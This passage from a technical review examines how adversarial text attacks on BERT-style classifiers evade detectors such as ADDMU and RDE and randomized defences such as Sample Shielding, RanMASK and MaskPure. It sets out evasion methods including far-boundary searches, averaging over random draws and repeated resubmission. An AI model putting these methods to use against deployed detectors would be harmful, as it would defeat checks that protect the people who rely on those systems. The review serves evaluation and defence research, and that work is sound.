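ADDMU then converts each measure into a p-value, the share of clean texts with an uncertainty at least as high as that of the text being tested, and combines the two p-values by Fisher's method. If 10% of clean texts have at least as high a model uncertainty and 5% have at least as high a data uncertainty, the product of the p-values is 0.005. If the measures are independent, the combined p-value is 0.005 × (1 − ln 0.005), or about 0.03. A text is more suspicious when its combined p-value is smaller.

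Half of each test set was adversarial and half unaltered. Yin and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts. The table shows the share of TextFooler's examples that each detector then caught with BERT as the classifier, first for early-stopped examples and then for far-boundary ones. (Both detector papers call this the true positive rate but define it in words that describe precision. The F1 scores they print fit the catch rate.)

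| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 40.2 → 44.1 |
| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 | 48.5 → 52.1 |
| MSP | 64.0 → 31.2 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 73.9 → 66.0 | 56.7 → 26.8 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 46.3 → 43.1 |
| DIST | 64.0 → 20.7 | 94.5 → 66.6 | 73.8 → 54.8 | 37.2 → 27.2 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 78.7 → 72.8 | 68.9 → 53.6 |

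RDE's detection rate fell by about half on SST-2 and by more than half on Yelp. The rates for MSP and DIST also fell sharply, as expected, since both depend on how close a text is to the decision boundary. Perplexity and FGWS mostly kept their detection rates, probably because a longer search leaves more odd or rare words to detect, although FGWS fell from 37.6% to 20.4% against BAE on SST-2. A later section covers the adaptive test that FGWS's designers ran.

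Averaged over all four attacks and all four datasets, RDE's catch rate fell from 63.6% on ordinary examples to 45.2% on far-boundary ones, and ADDMU's fell from 73.5% to 65.8%. RDE's drop was uneven. On Yelp, it caught 65.2% of ordinary BAE examples and 66.4% of far-boundary ones, and its rate also held steady against TextBugger. Its Yelp result for TextFooler needs some caution, because Yin and colleagues' version of RDE caught only 72.0% of ordinary examples, whereas Yoo and colleagues had reported 97.9% for the same attack and dataset, also with TextAttack's public BERT model. On SST-2 and AG News, the two teams' figures for ordinary examples nearly agree.

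ADDMU itself loses more on far-boundary examples than the paper's text suggests. The paper states that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance, but on BERT this holds for the catch rate in only eight of 16 combinations, though it holds for AUC in all 16. (For TextFooler on SST-2, a second table in the paper gives ADDMU's far-boundary catch rate as 59.4% instead of 62.0%.) With RoBERTa as the classifier, ADDMU fell from 78.4% to 54.6% against TextFooler on SST-2, although RDE did worse, falling from 73.9% to 40.5%. ADDMU also had the benefit of being tuned with adversarial examples, while RDE used the settings from its original paper.

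Data uncertainty weakened more than model uncertainty on far-boundary examples. On SNLI, data uncertainty alone caught 59.6% of TextFooler's early-stopped examples but only 31.6% of the far-boundary ones, while model uncertainty alone caught 65.1% and 60.2%. On the far-boundary examples, model uncertainty alone therefore did better than the two combined, which caught 53.6%. This fits the worked example, because masking a word resembles undoing a substitution, which is less likely to change the label once the text is well past the boundary. Yin and colleagues suggest that the weakness on SNLI also arises because random masking produces poor variants of its short sentence pairs.

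### What going further costs the attacker

For TextFooler, reaching the higher probability took between 4% and 19% more queries, depending on the dataset. On Yelp, the average rose from 476 to 496 queries, and the success rate against BERT barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.7%. Multiplying the success rate by the share of examples that the detector missed gives an estimate of how often an attack produced an undetected error. On Yelp, this estimate rises from 26% to 64% with RDE as the detector, and from 20% to 25% with ADDMU.

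Requiring attacks to reach a set probability before they stop lowers the success rate of weaker attacks more. The Pruthi attack's success rate on SNLI fell from 74.4% to 50.9% because many texts never reached the required probability. ADDMU caught a smaller share of the remaining examples (44.9% instead of 55.7%), but undetected errors still fell from 33% to 28% of attacks. A lower catch rate on far-boundary examples therefore doesn't always mean that the attacker does better. A determined attacker could look for a far-boundary example and fall back on an ordinary one when the search fails. An evaluator can simulate this by saving both versions of each text and counting the defence as beaten if either gets through.

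MSP still works on some datasets, which shows a limit of the test. It caught 66.0% of the far-boundary TextFooler examples on Yelp and 82.0% on AG News, even though Yin and colleagues had matched the average confidence on adversarial and unaltered texts. With the averages matched, a detector that uses only confidence should have caught around 10%, close to chance. MSP probably did better because the attack still stops early, once confidence reaches 0.9. Its examples would then cluster a little above that value, while BERT labels most unaltered Yelp reviews with even higher confidence. Raising the threshold shifts this cluster but still leaves a pattern that a detector can use, so evaluators should test several thresholds, such as 0.9 and 0.99.

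### Were the older detectors worse than guessing?

The *ADDMU* abstract states that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. The claim rests on F1, a score that combines the share of adversarial texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In a test set that is half adversarial,

F1 = 2t / (t + f + 1),

where t is the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. A detector that tosses a coin has t = f = 0.5 and an F1 of 50, and this is the random guess that Yin and colleagues use for comparison. But the coin flags half of all innocent texts, and they held RDE to a limit of 10%.

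| Detector | Adversarial texts caught | Unaltered texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50.0 |
| Flags every text | 100% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Flags 10% of texts at random | 10% | 10% | 16.7 |
| RDE, far-boundary TextFooler, SST-2 | 31.9% | 10% | 45.0 |

The fair comparison for RDE is random flagging at the same false-positive rate, which scores about 17. A coin flip is a poor baseline because a program that flags everything would look like a good detector against it. RDE scores well above 17 and is about three times as likely to flag an adversarial text as an unaltered one. Its AUC on far-boundary examples stayed above 72, against 50 for chance, in every BERT and RoBERTa test.

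So RDE became much weaker but not useless. It came closest to random guessing on ordinary, early-stopped TextFooler examples in a small experiment with an LSTM, where its F1 was 15.6. It scored 24.0 on far-boundary examples, while ADDMU scored 93.7 on the early-stopped examples and 89.3 on the far-boundary ones. RDE's performance evidently depends on the kind of classifier as well as on the stopping point.

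### Whether far-boundary examples keep their meaning

A longer search may push a text further from its original meaning, and the classifier may then be right to change its label. Yin and colleagues checked this on SST-2 and Yelp with examples from TextFooler, BAE and Pruthi, taking 50 from each. They counted grammatical errors with an automatic checker and asked crowd workers to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

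| Measure | Dataset | Early-stopped | Far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors relative to the original | SST-2 | 1.117 | 1.129 |
| Grammatical errors relative to the original | Yelp | 1.209 | 1.233 |
| Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | SST-2 | 3.960 | 3.900 |
| Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | Yelp | 4.113 | 4.082 |

The differences are very small, but averages can hide individual failures. One example in the paper is a news item about Cisco's plan to invest $12 million in a research centre over five years. The early-stopped version replaces "company" with "firm", and the classifier gives its wrong label a probability of 63%. The far-boundary version reaches 95%, but one of its three changes turns "five years" into "five decades". The article's topic stays the same, so the classifier is still wrong, but this version is not a paraphrase. In another example, one substitution ("play" for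 "Game" in "Video Game Awards") reaches 90%, so a far-boundary example doesn't always need more changes than an ordinary one.

A second check casts more doubt on the examples themselves. Yin and colleagues asked workers to relabel attacked reviews as positive or negative, and compared those ADDMU had caught with those it had missed.

| Dataset and attack | Sentiment changed, among caught | Sentiment changed, among missed |
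|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

In one of the missed texts, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The classifier is right to call that sentence negative, so it isn't an adversarial example and a detector shouldn't flag it. If the workers' labels are correct, removing such texts raises ADDMU's catch rate against BAE on SST-2 from 45.9% to about 65%. Some of the changed labels may be careless mistakes, since the task paid five cents and took about ten seconds. The paper gives no error rate for the same workers on unaltered reviews.

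The detection scores printed beside these figures match the early-stopped examples, so the relabelling seems to cover only those. Relabelling matters more for far-boundary examples, because an attack that searches for texts the classifier rates as strongly negative may find some that really are negative. A detector's misses on these would be weak evidence about its quality. The ratings of meaning suggest that the problem is not much worse for far-boundary examples than for ordinary ones, but they come from two datasets and don't directly measure whether the label has changed.

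### What the designers of RDE had already conceded

Yoo and colleagues had tested the same weakness themselves. In a section on stronger adversaries, they assumed an attacker who knows that RDE relies on the classifier's representations and therefore continues the attack until the wrong label's probability exceeds 0.9. They tested this attack only on IMDB and reported only AUC.

| Classifier and attack | RDE, early-stopped | RDE, above 0.9 | RDE+, above 0.9 |
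|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, TextFooler | 98.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| BERT, PWWS | 95.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa, PWWS | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Much of the contrast between this loss of three to six points and the collapse that Yin and colleagues report comes from the measure used. AUC averages a detector's performance over all possible false-positive rates, including rates that no operator would accept. In Yin and colleagues' results for TextFooler on SST-2, RDE's AUC fell only from 86.5 to 81.5, while its catch rate at the 10% limit fell from 62.9% to 31.9%. The loss on IMDB may therefore have been more serious than it appears from the AUC figures, though RDE performed much better there to begin with.

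Yoo and colleagues proposed a repair called RDE+. It updates the classifier five times using 80 early-stopped adversarial examples that the system has already detected, so that the classifier becomes less certain about such texts. This recovered between one and three points of AUC. Since the update changes the classifier, a convincing test of RDE+ would have to run new attacks against the updated version.

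They also conceded that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE by attacking its likelihood score directly. They didn't run that attack, but approximated it by continuing the ordinary attack until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 0.99. The resulting texts were less grammatical, less fluent and less similar to the originals, and they concluded that people or other detectors would notice them. That may be true of a search that only raises the classifier's confidence, but an attack on the likelihood score might need fewer changes.

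### Attacks that take the detector into account

The far-boundary attack is not a full test of ADDMU either, because it queries only the classifier. Yin and colleagues made the attack harder to detect for detectors that rely on low confidence, then proposed ADDMU, which relies on something else. A full test would re-run the attack until the classifier gives the wrong label and ADDMU raises no alarm. The attack could then stop immediately, by the argument at the start of this section, although ADDMU's random choices complicate this.

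Such an attack would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. ADDMU averages its model uncertainty over ten slightly masked copies of the text, so with the settings for BERT it needs about 200 runs of the classifier to judge one text. The attack could avoid most of this computation by applying ADDMU only to texts that the classifier already mislabels.

No published attack on ADDMU itself seems to be well known. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) tested Bayesian neural networks, which express uncertainty by averaging over many versions of a network. ADDMU's dropout runs approximate this with less computation. The systems rejected images when their predictions were highly uncertain. Iterative attacks that aimed only at a wrong label defeated this check almost completely, and a two-stage attack that also reduced the uncertainty did better still.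 A weaker attack, FGSM, had much less success. ADDMU may fail in a similar way, but the result doesn't necessarily carry over to text, because attackers can adjust an image's pixels smoothly, whereas a text attack has to choose among whole words or characters.

An attacker may also want the opposite outcome, in which the detector raises an alarm but the classifier still gives the correct label. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that alters texts in this way to make people stop trusting the detector. A 10% false-positive rate measured on unaltered texts doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, and neither does a search for wrong labels, however long it runs.

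### The stopping point in adversarial training

Developers who train on adversarial examples must also choose when the attack stops. In a further experiment on SST-2, Yin and colleagues added either early-stopped or far-boundary TextFooler examples to the training data, then tested the new classifiers against both versions of the attack.

| Examples added in training | Success rate, early-stopped attack | Success rate, far-boundary attack |
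|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped | 87.2% | 82.3% |
| Far-boundary | 90.2% | 77.1% |

Each kind of training helped most against the kind of attack used in that training. A builder who trains and tests with the same stopping rule will therefore measure a somewhat larger benefit than the training provides against an attacker who uses a different rule.

They also sorted 11,199 early-stopped examples by ADDMU's two measures and trained on a quarter of them at a time. Examples with low data uncertainty and high model uncertainty worked best, reducing the attack's success rate to 85.05%, compared with 87.36% for the full set and 94.31% with no such examples. The best quarter beat the full set by only about two points, and results can vary more than that between training seeds.

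### Later detectors and the same shortcut

Far-boundary tests don't seem to have become standard practice after 2022. *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) states that attacks often produce examples just across the boundary because they stop once they fool the model. But its main results come from TextAttack's default settings, which stop at that point. The same settings produced the test examples in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023). *Alert-ME* (2023) also used standard attacks, reporting an average accuracy of 91% against TextFooler and PWWS, compared with 75% for an earlier detector.

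The sharpness detector is a good candidate for a far-boundary test. It searches for the small shift in the input's word vectors that most raises the loss on the classifier's predicted label, and treats a large rise as suspicious. The search shrinks its steps as it goes so that it gets about equally close to the maximum loss for every text. On early-stopped TextFooler examples with BERT, Zheng and colleagues report an AUC of 92.8 on SST-2, compared with 80.1 for RDE, and 98.8 on AG News, compared with 94.5 for RDE.

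The measure depends partly on distance from the boundary, as the worked example shows. Suppose the detector's shift always moves the total by 0.6 against the predicted label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that label's probability.

| Text | Total before the shift | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered review | +3.0 | 0.04 |
| Three substitutions (early-stopped) | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Four substitutions | −1.3 | 0.16 |
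| Wrong label at 90% | −2.2 | 0.08 |

The rise for the early-stopped text is about seven times that for the unaltered review, but only about twice that once the wrong label reaches 90%. This calculation assumes that the same small shift moves every total equally. Zheng and colleagues argue that adversarial texts lie in narrow valleys of the loss, where a small shift has an unusually large effect. If that remains true far from the boundary, their detector could keep much of its advantage. Running the same attacks with a minimum probability of 0.9 and then 0.99 for the wrong label would show whether it does.

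## Testing defences that use random choices

A voting defence such as Sample Shielding classifies random portions of a text, so it can label the same text correctly one time and wrongly the next. An attack that stops at the first wrong label can therefore succeed either by finding a text that the defended model usually gets wrong or by querying so often that one unlucky set of portions produces an error.

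Suppose a defended model labels every altered version of a review correctly 98% of the time. If an attack makes 300 queries, each with new, independent random choices, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. The attack stops at the first error and records a success, but the model still mislabels the returned text only 2% of the time. An evaluator who counts these errors would report an accuracy near 0%, but she would report about 98% if she submitted each returned text once more.

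### Four results for one defence

This problem appears clearly in the paper that introduced Sample Shielding, *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022). Sample Shielding takes k random samples of a text, each containing 30% of its words, classifies each sample and outputs the majority label.

The table shows their results for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler.

| Model that the attack queried | What they scored | Votes | Texts | Accuracy |
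|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | Undefended BERT | none | 1,000 | 1% |
| Undefended BERT | Shielded BERT | 100 | 1,000 | 74% |
| Shielded BERT | The attack's own last draw | 30 | 100 | 18% |
| Shielded BERT | A fresh draw on the same texts | 30 | 100 | 80% |

They reduced the votes to 30 and the texts to 100 for the re-run attack because every query requires one run of the classifier per vote. The static result of 74% is therefore not strictly comparable with the two below it. Those two use the same altered texts and the same number of votes, so the 62-point gap between them comes entirely from the draw. The shielded model got 82 texts wrong on the attack's last draw and 20 wrong on a fresh one, so at least 62 of the 82 errors did not recur. The 80% accuracy on the fresh draw was also typical. When Rusert and Srinivasan rescored the altered IMDB texts 100 times, the median accuracy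 was above 80% and the lowest was 75%.

An attack is less likely to find a lucky draw when the defence uses more votes. If 65% of a text's possible samples lead to the right label, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time with 30 votes, but only about 0.07% of the time with 100. Over 1,000 queries, the attack would almost certainly produce an error with 30 votes, but would have only about an even chance with 100. The 18% might have been considerably higher if the re-run attack had used 100 votes, as the static test did.

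The defence seems to work better against an attacker who knows about it. With word sampling and a fresh draw, accuracy was higher after the re-run attack than on the replayed texts in all 36 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. For BERT on Yelp under TextFooler, it was 90% after the re-run attack and 69.9% on the replayed texts. Early stopping probably explains much of this difference. Undefended BERT always gives the same answer to the same text, so the attack had to keep changing words until the text crossed the decision boundary. Against the shielded model, the attack could stop as soon as one vote went wrong, often before it had moved the text far towards the boundary.

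### When the attacker can try again

The relevant figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The 74% applies to an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, doesn't know about the shield, and submits one text. The 80% applies to one who also runs the shield on his own computer, using this particular attack, but still submits only once. The 18% applies to an attacker, such as a spammer, who can query the deployed system repeatedly and needs only one error, because the attack's last draw is a successful submission.

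Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an even simpler attacker, who sends the same input again and again without changing it. He needs to see only the predicted label. If the model labels the input correctly with probability p on each independent draw, it does so N times in a row with probability

p^N.

If a text has a 98% chance of surviving each independent attempt, its chance of surviving every attempt is 82% after ten and 13% after 100. Rescoring a set of texts 100 times, as Rusert and Srinivasan did, does not measure this risk. Each of their 100 accuracies counts the texts that survived one draw, but a persistent attacker fails only on texts that survive every draw. If every text had a 98% chance of surviving each draw, each rescoring would give an accuracy of about 98%, yet only about 13% of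 the texts would survive all 100.

Rusert and Srinivasan argue that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries. This is a reasonable objection to running TextFooler against a live system, but a weaker one to resubmitting the same text ten times, especially from different accounts. The site could save its first answer to each text and repeat it, but the attacker could then change a comma to get a new random draw.

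Lucas and colleagues recommend removing the randomness where possible, by using the same random choices for every input. They tested this on image classifiers, including one that adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a vote on the label. The random version was less robust than the fixed one against repeated submissions, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. Against an attack that follows the model's gradients, the two versions performed about equally once each vote used at least five copies.

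Their claim that fixing the random choices doesn't reduce robustness is less convincing for another defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with random noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. The experiment doesn't show whether the random version is really harder to fool or the noise just made the attack less effective.

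An evaluator can test a text defence both with random choices and with those choices fixed. An attack re-run against the fixed version can safely stop at the first error. But the choices must be the same for all texts. If the system computed its random seed from the text, every altered version would still get a new draw, and an unlucky draw would be permanent for that text. In the opening example, the attacker would almost certainly find an error within 300 versions, and that text would fail every time.

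### Whether noise protects the model or misleads the attack

Rusert and Srinivasan interpret the 80% as evidence that random feedback makes attacks unreliable, and it clearly did for the four attacks they tried. If 80% of a text's samples lead to the right label, the share in a vote of 30 samples has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Deleting one word from a long review may change the true share by only a point or two. An attack that relies on single votes would then rank the words almost at random.

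If an attack fails only because the defence's random choices vary the answers to a query, the weakness is in the attack, and an attacker can remove it by repeating each query and averaging the answers. An attacker with more knowledge can always ignore that knowledge and use the simpler attack. So if the classifier is more accurate against the better-informed attacker than against the less-informed one, the better-informed attacker is using the extra knowledge badly.

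*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a similar point for images with a deliberately worthless defence. Its code adds a little random noise to the image, then reports 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. This completely stopped two of the three attacks supplied for the first stage of the authors' contest. The noise kept moving the boundary that one attack tried to follow, and the all-or-nothing output hid the small changes in probability that the other needed. A voting defence for text can unintentionally have both a moving boundary and an all-or-nothing output.

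The best evidence on text comes from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their defence, RanMASK, makes copies of a text, hides a random share of the words in each, and combines the classifier's answers. Unlike Sample Shielding, it trains the classifier on masked texts. They compared two ways of combining the answers from 100 copies. One counts each copy's predicted label as a vote, and the other averages the classifier's raw scores. The table gives accuracies in per cent for BERT on AG News and includes SAFER, the defence that swaps in random synonyms. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words.

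| Defence | TextFooler, votes | TextFooler, averaged scores | DeepWordBug, votes | DeepWordBug, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6 | 26.1 | 78.4 | 31.9 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 68.6 | 13.2 | 77.1 | 23.4 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 51.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 39.6 |

Undefended BERT had 5.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 16.6% under DeepWordBug. All these attacks were re-run against the defended models, so re-running an attack is not enough to reveal the problem.

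Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to how little the votes change. If all 100 copies vote for the right label both before and after a substitution, the vote count gives a greedy attack no sign of progress, even if the substitution has made the classifier much less certain. Averaged scores reveal that progress, so the attack can keep the substitution and add others. The results in the table fit this explanation. Masking 5% of the words leaves the copies nearly identical, so they almost always vote alike, and accuracy under TextFooler falls by 55 points when the attack has access to averaged scores. Masking 90% produces more varied votes, and accuracy falls by only about five points.

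The choice of output can therefore lead a builder to pick the wrong setting. Masking 5% of the words looks better than masking 90% when judged by votes, but is far worse when judged by averaged scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for evaluating defences, although they expect votes to help in deployed systems.

The comparison between voting and averaging is flawed because averaging changes both the scores the attack receives and how the system decides. A cleaner test would give the attack the averaged scores but count a success only when the vote is wrong. Voting also doesn't always give higher measured accuracy. On IMDB, RoBERTa with 30% of the words masked kept 18.0% accuracy under TextFooler with voting and 23.5% with averaged scores. Lucky draws may have contributed, since attacks on long reviews make the most queries.

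### MaskPure and the value of hiding the score

A later defence, *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), makes 11 copies of a text, masks a random 30% of the words in each, fills the gaps with a BERT model trained on similar texts, and classifies the results. Gietz and Kalita tried three outputs, and comparing them shows how an attack's success depends on what it can see. The vote-share output gives the fraction of copies that vote for each label. The winner-only output gives 1 for the label with the most votes and 0 for the others. The third output averages the classifier's probabilities across the copies. The table gives accuracies in per cent under re-run attacks on 1,000 AG News texts.

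| Output shown to the attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Vote shares | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Winner only | 84.0 | 87.8 |
| No defence | 16.5 | 37.1 |

For any given draw, the vote shares and the winner-only output give the same label. The rise from 69.3% to 84.0% under TextFooler therefore comes from giving the attack less information, not from better classification.

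Gietz and Kalita present the winner-only version as their strongest result, though they also call for attacks that cope better with voting. Hiding the scores has some value if the deployed system returns only a label, but the evaluator should then use an attack that needs only labels, not TextFooler. Because the defence is random, an attacker can also submit the same text many times, count how often each label comes back, and so recover a graded score even though the system tries to hide it.

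The 53.5% for averaged probabilities is probably the most informative of the three TextFooler results, and it still suggests that MaskPure helps. It is slightly above the 47.3% for RanMASK with 90% masking, but TextFooler was also less effective in Gietz and Kalita's experiments, where it reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 16.5%, than in Zeng and colleagues', where it reduced it to 5.6%. Gietz and Kalita's comparison table instead uses RanMASK's 68.6%, which comes from masking 5% of the words and counting votes. Zeng and colleagues had warned that this combination could mislead.

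### An attack that averages over the draws

A sound attack on a random defence aims at the model's average behaviour. Let r be one set of random choices, T_r(x′) the sample of the altered text x′ that they produce, and F_y the classifier's probability for the true label. The attack tries to lower

s(x′) = E_r[F_y(T_r(x′))] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ F_y(T_rⱼ(x′)),

where E_r is the average over all possible draws and m is the number of draws used to estimate it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this expectation over transformation. In their image attacks, they averaged the gradients over several draws before each step. A greedy text attack needs no gradients and can use s(x′) wherever it would otherwise use the score from a single query. The search then runs as follows.

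1. Rank the words by how far deleting each one lowers s, and choose the substitute that lowers s the most.
2. When the estimate suggests that the defence now fails on most draws, check this with new draws. If it doesn't, continue the search.
3. After the search, score the returned text on another set of draws that the search has never used.

The last step matters because the search selects the text with the lowest of many noisy scores. That score is probably low partly by luck, so reusing the same draws would exaggerate the attack's success. For a voting defence, the evaluator should use the average to guide the search but the vote itself to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

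Averaging over m random draws requires m runs of the classifier per query. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack made 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so with 100 draws per query it would need about 113,000 runs per review. At the speed Yoo and Qi measured, 1,000 reviews would take about 20 days, which helps explain why Rusert and Srinivasan used fewer texts and votes.

An evaluator who controls the random choices can considerably reduce the number of runs by testing every candidate on the same 100 samples. Sample Shielding keeps 30% of the words in each sample, so any single word appears in about 30 of the 100, and only those need another run when that word changes. This lowers the total to about 34,000 runs per review, roughly what the re-run attack with 30 votes would need for the same number of queries. Using the same samples also removes much of the noise from the comparison between two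 candidates. But if the evaluator keeps them for the whole search, the attack may end up working only on those samples, so she should draw a new set after each accepted substitution.

The clearest results for averaging come from images. One defence in Athalye and colleagues' study randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers' strongest attack used a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers' attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. Averaging over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

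That rule is very strict, since an image that is misclassified on 90% of draws would meet it only 35% of the time. They also applied the rule to a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, which they attacked using the average gradient from ten draws at each step. Accuracy was 0% by the ordinary count and still below 10% by the strict one. Most of the adversarial images therefore fooled the network reliably, unlike the texts that TextFooler found against Sample Shielding.

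Averaging may do less damage for text, because an attack can run out of acceptable synonyms before most samples fail. Rusert and Srinivasan, Zeng and colleagues, and Gietz and Kalita all ran standard attacks that stop at the first error, so their results don't show how far accuracy would fall under the full procedure. Zeng and colleagues' averaged scores come closest to it, and SAFER's fall in accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1% suggests that the difference could be large.

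### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike most defences, random masking allows a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack. If the mask hides every word the attacker changed, the masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the original text, so the classifier must give both the same label. The attacker can therefore influence only the copies that leave at least one changed word visible.

Suppose a text has h words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker changes d. The share of copies that he can influence is

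Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Let p be the share of all masked copies of the original text that the classifier labels correctly, and p′ the same share for the altered text. Zeng and colleagues prove that

p − p′ ≤ βΔ,

where β is the share of correct labels among those copies of the original that leave at least one of the d positions visible. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of these into errors. If p − βΔ is still above 0.5, the majority over all possible masks remains correct whatever the attacker writes in those d positions.

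AG News texts average 43 words, so masking 90% of the words leaves about four visible in each copy. The formula gives the following requirements.

| Words changed | Copies the attacker can influence | p required if β = 1 | p required if β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 26% | 76% | 68% |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 84% |
| 6 | 46% | 96% | 93% |
| 7 | 52% | impossible | impossible |

Checking every mask would take too long, so Zeng and colleagues label 5,000 randomly masked copies and calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 95% confidence. They report that RanMASK can certify more than half of the AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the SST-2 texts against any change to two. On SST-2, certifying texts against changes to two words required masking at least 70% of the words, which reduced accuracy on unaltered text to 83.3%, compared with 92.4%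 when they masked 30%.

The certified word counts appear to be one too high. When 20% of the words are masked, a single changed word remains visible in 80% of the copies, so with β = p the condition can't hold for even one word. Yet Zeng and colleagues report one certified word for the median SST-2 text at that masking rate. Their printed algorithm increases d after each success and returns the first value that fails the test, which would explain the discrepancy. If their code does the same, the count of five on AG News should be four, and the count of two on SST-2 should be one.

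MaskPure uses the same theorem, because its copies are also identical when the mask hides every changed word, provided the model fills the gaps the same way each time. Gietz and Kalita report one certified word on AG News with 30% masking, the rate they used in their attack experiments. By the same calculation, the theorem certifies no words at that rate, so the accuracies under attack at that setting have no guarantee.

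The value of β depends on which words the attacker changes, but Zeng and colleagues estimate it for random positions and then replace it with p, because the two were very close. An attacker chooses the most informative words, and the classifier is probably right more often when it can see them. The true β may therefore be higher than the estimate, which would make the certificate overstate the classifier's robustness. Setting β to 1 avoids this problem but certifies fewer texts.

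Even a correct certificate applies only to the majority label over all possible masks, which a deployed system estimates from a sample. If 51% of the masks lead to the right label, a vote of 11 randomly masked copies will be wrong nearly half the time. An attacker could get a certified text misclassified by resubmitting it until a vote goes wrong. Using more copies in each vote reduces this risk, as does certifying only texts with a majority well above 50%.

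### Combining a certificate with an attack

For a defence that uses random choices, V from the earlier section becomes the share of texts for which the defended model labels each version allowed by the constraints correctly on most random draws. A certificate still gives a lower bound on V and an attack still gives an upper bound, as long as both use the same constraints and the evaluator scores the attack over enough new draws.

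Published figures often don't meet that condition. For RoBERTa on AG News with 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues certify more than 50% of texts against changes to five words, yet only 42.7% survive TextFooler when the model averages its scores. The supposed lower limit is above the upper one, but both numbers can be right because the certificate covers changes to at most five words and TextFooler may change more.

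To get a usable range, an evaluator should limit the attack to the number of changed words that the certificate covers. If a certificate covers 50% of texts for four changed words, and an averaged attack that changes at most four leaves 70% correct, V is between 50% and 70%. The 20% gap consists of texts that the attack failed to break and the certificate doesn't cover. A better attack or a tighter proof might narrow the range, but it may stay wide because the certificate also covers changes that reverse the meaning, which no fair attack would make.

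*RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to extend this kind of guarantee to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a document to change its position. The limits on V would work the same way there, with a document's rank in place of a text's label.

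## Checking whether the attack failed only because its search was blocked

A greedy attack selects changes by comparing the defended model's scores. If those scores no longer indicate which substitutions bring a text closer to the decision boundary, the attack fails even when many adversarial examples exist. The model's accuracy under attack then looks the same as a robust model's, so the evaluator also has to find out why the attack failed.

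Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed, without proof, that the defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking described in the first section. Some included a step with no usable gradient. Others made random choices, or ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. New attacks that worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

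Most text attacks use no gradients, but a defence can also hide the changes in probability that they follow instead.

### How a temperature hides the scores

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Its builder can first divide the logits by a number T, the temperature:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T),

where l_c is the logit for label c. The usual setting is T = 1. A much lower temperature pushes the top label's probability towards 100%, and a much higher one pushes all the labels towards equal probabilities. Neither changes which label comes first, so the model makes the same predictions as before and the same altered texts fool it.

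The review from the section on stopping points shows what happens to the search. The total evidence for its true label, z, is that label's logit minus the other label's. At temperature T, the true label's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). The table shows the effect of each of the four substitutions on its own.

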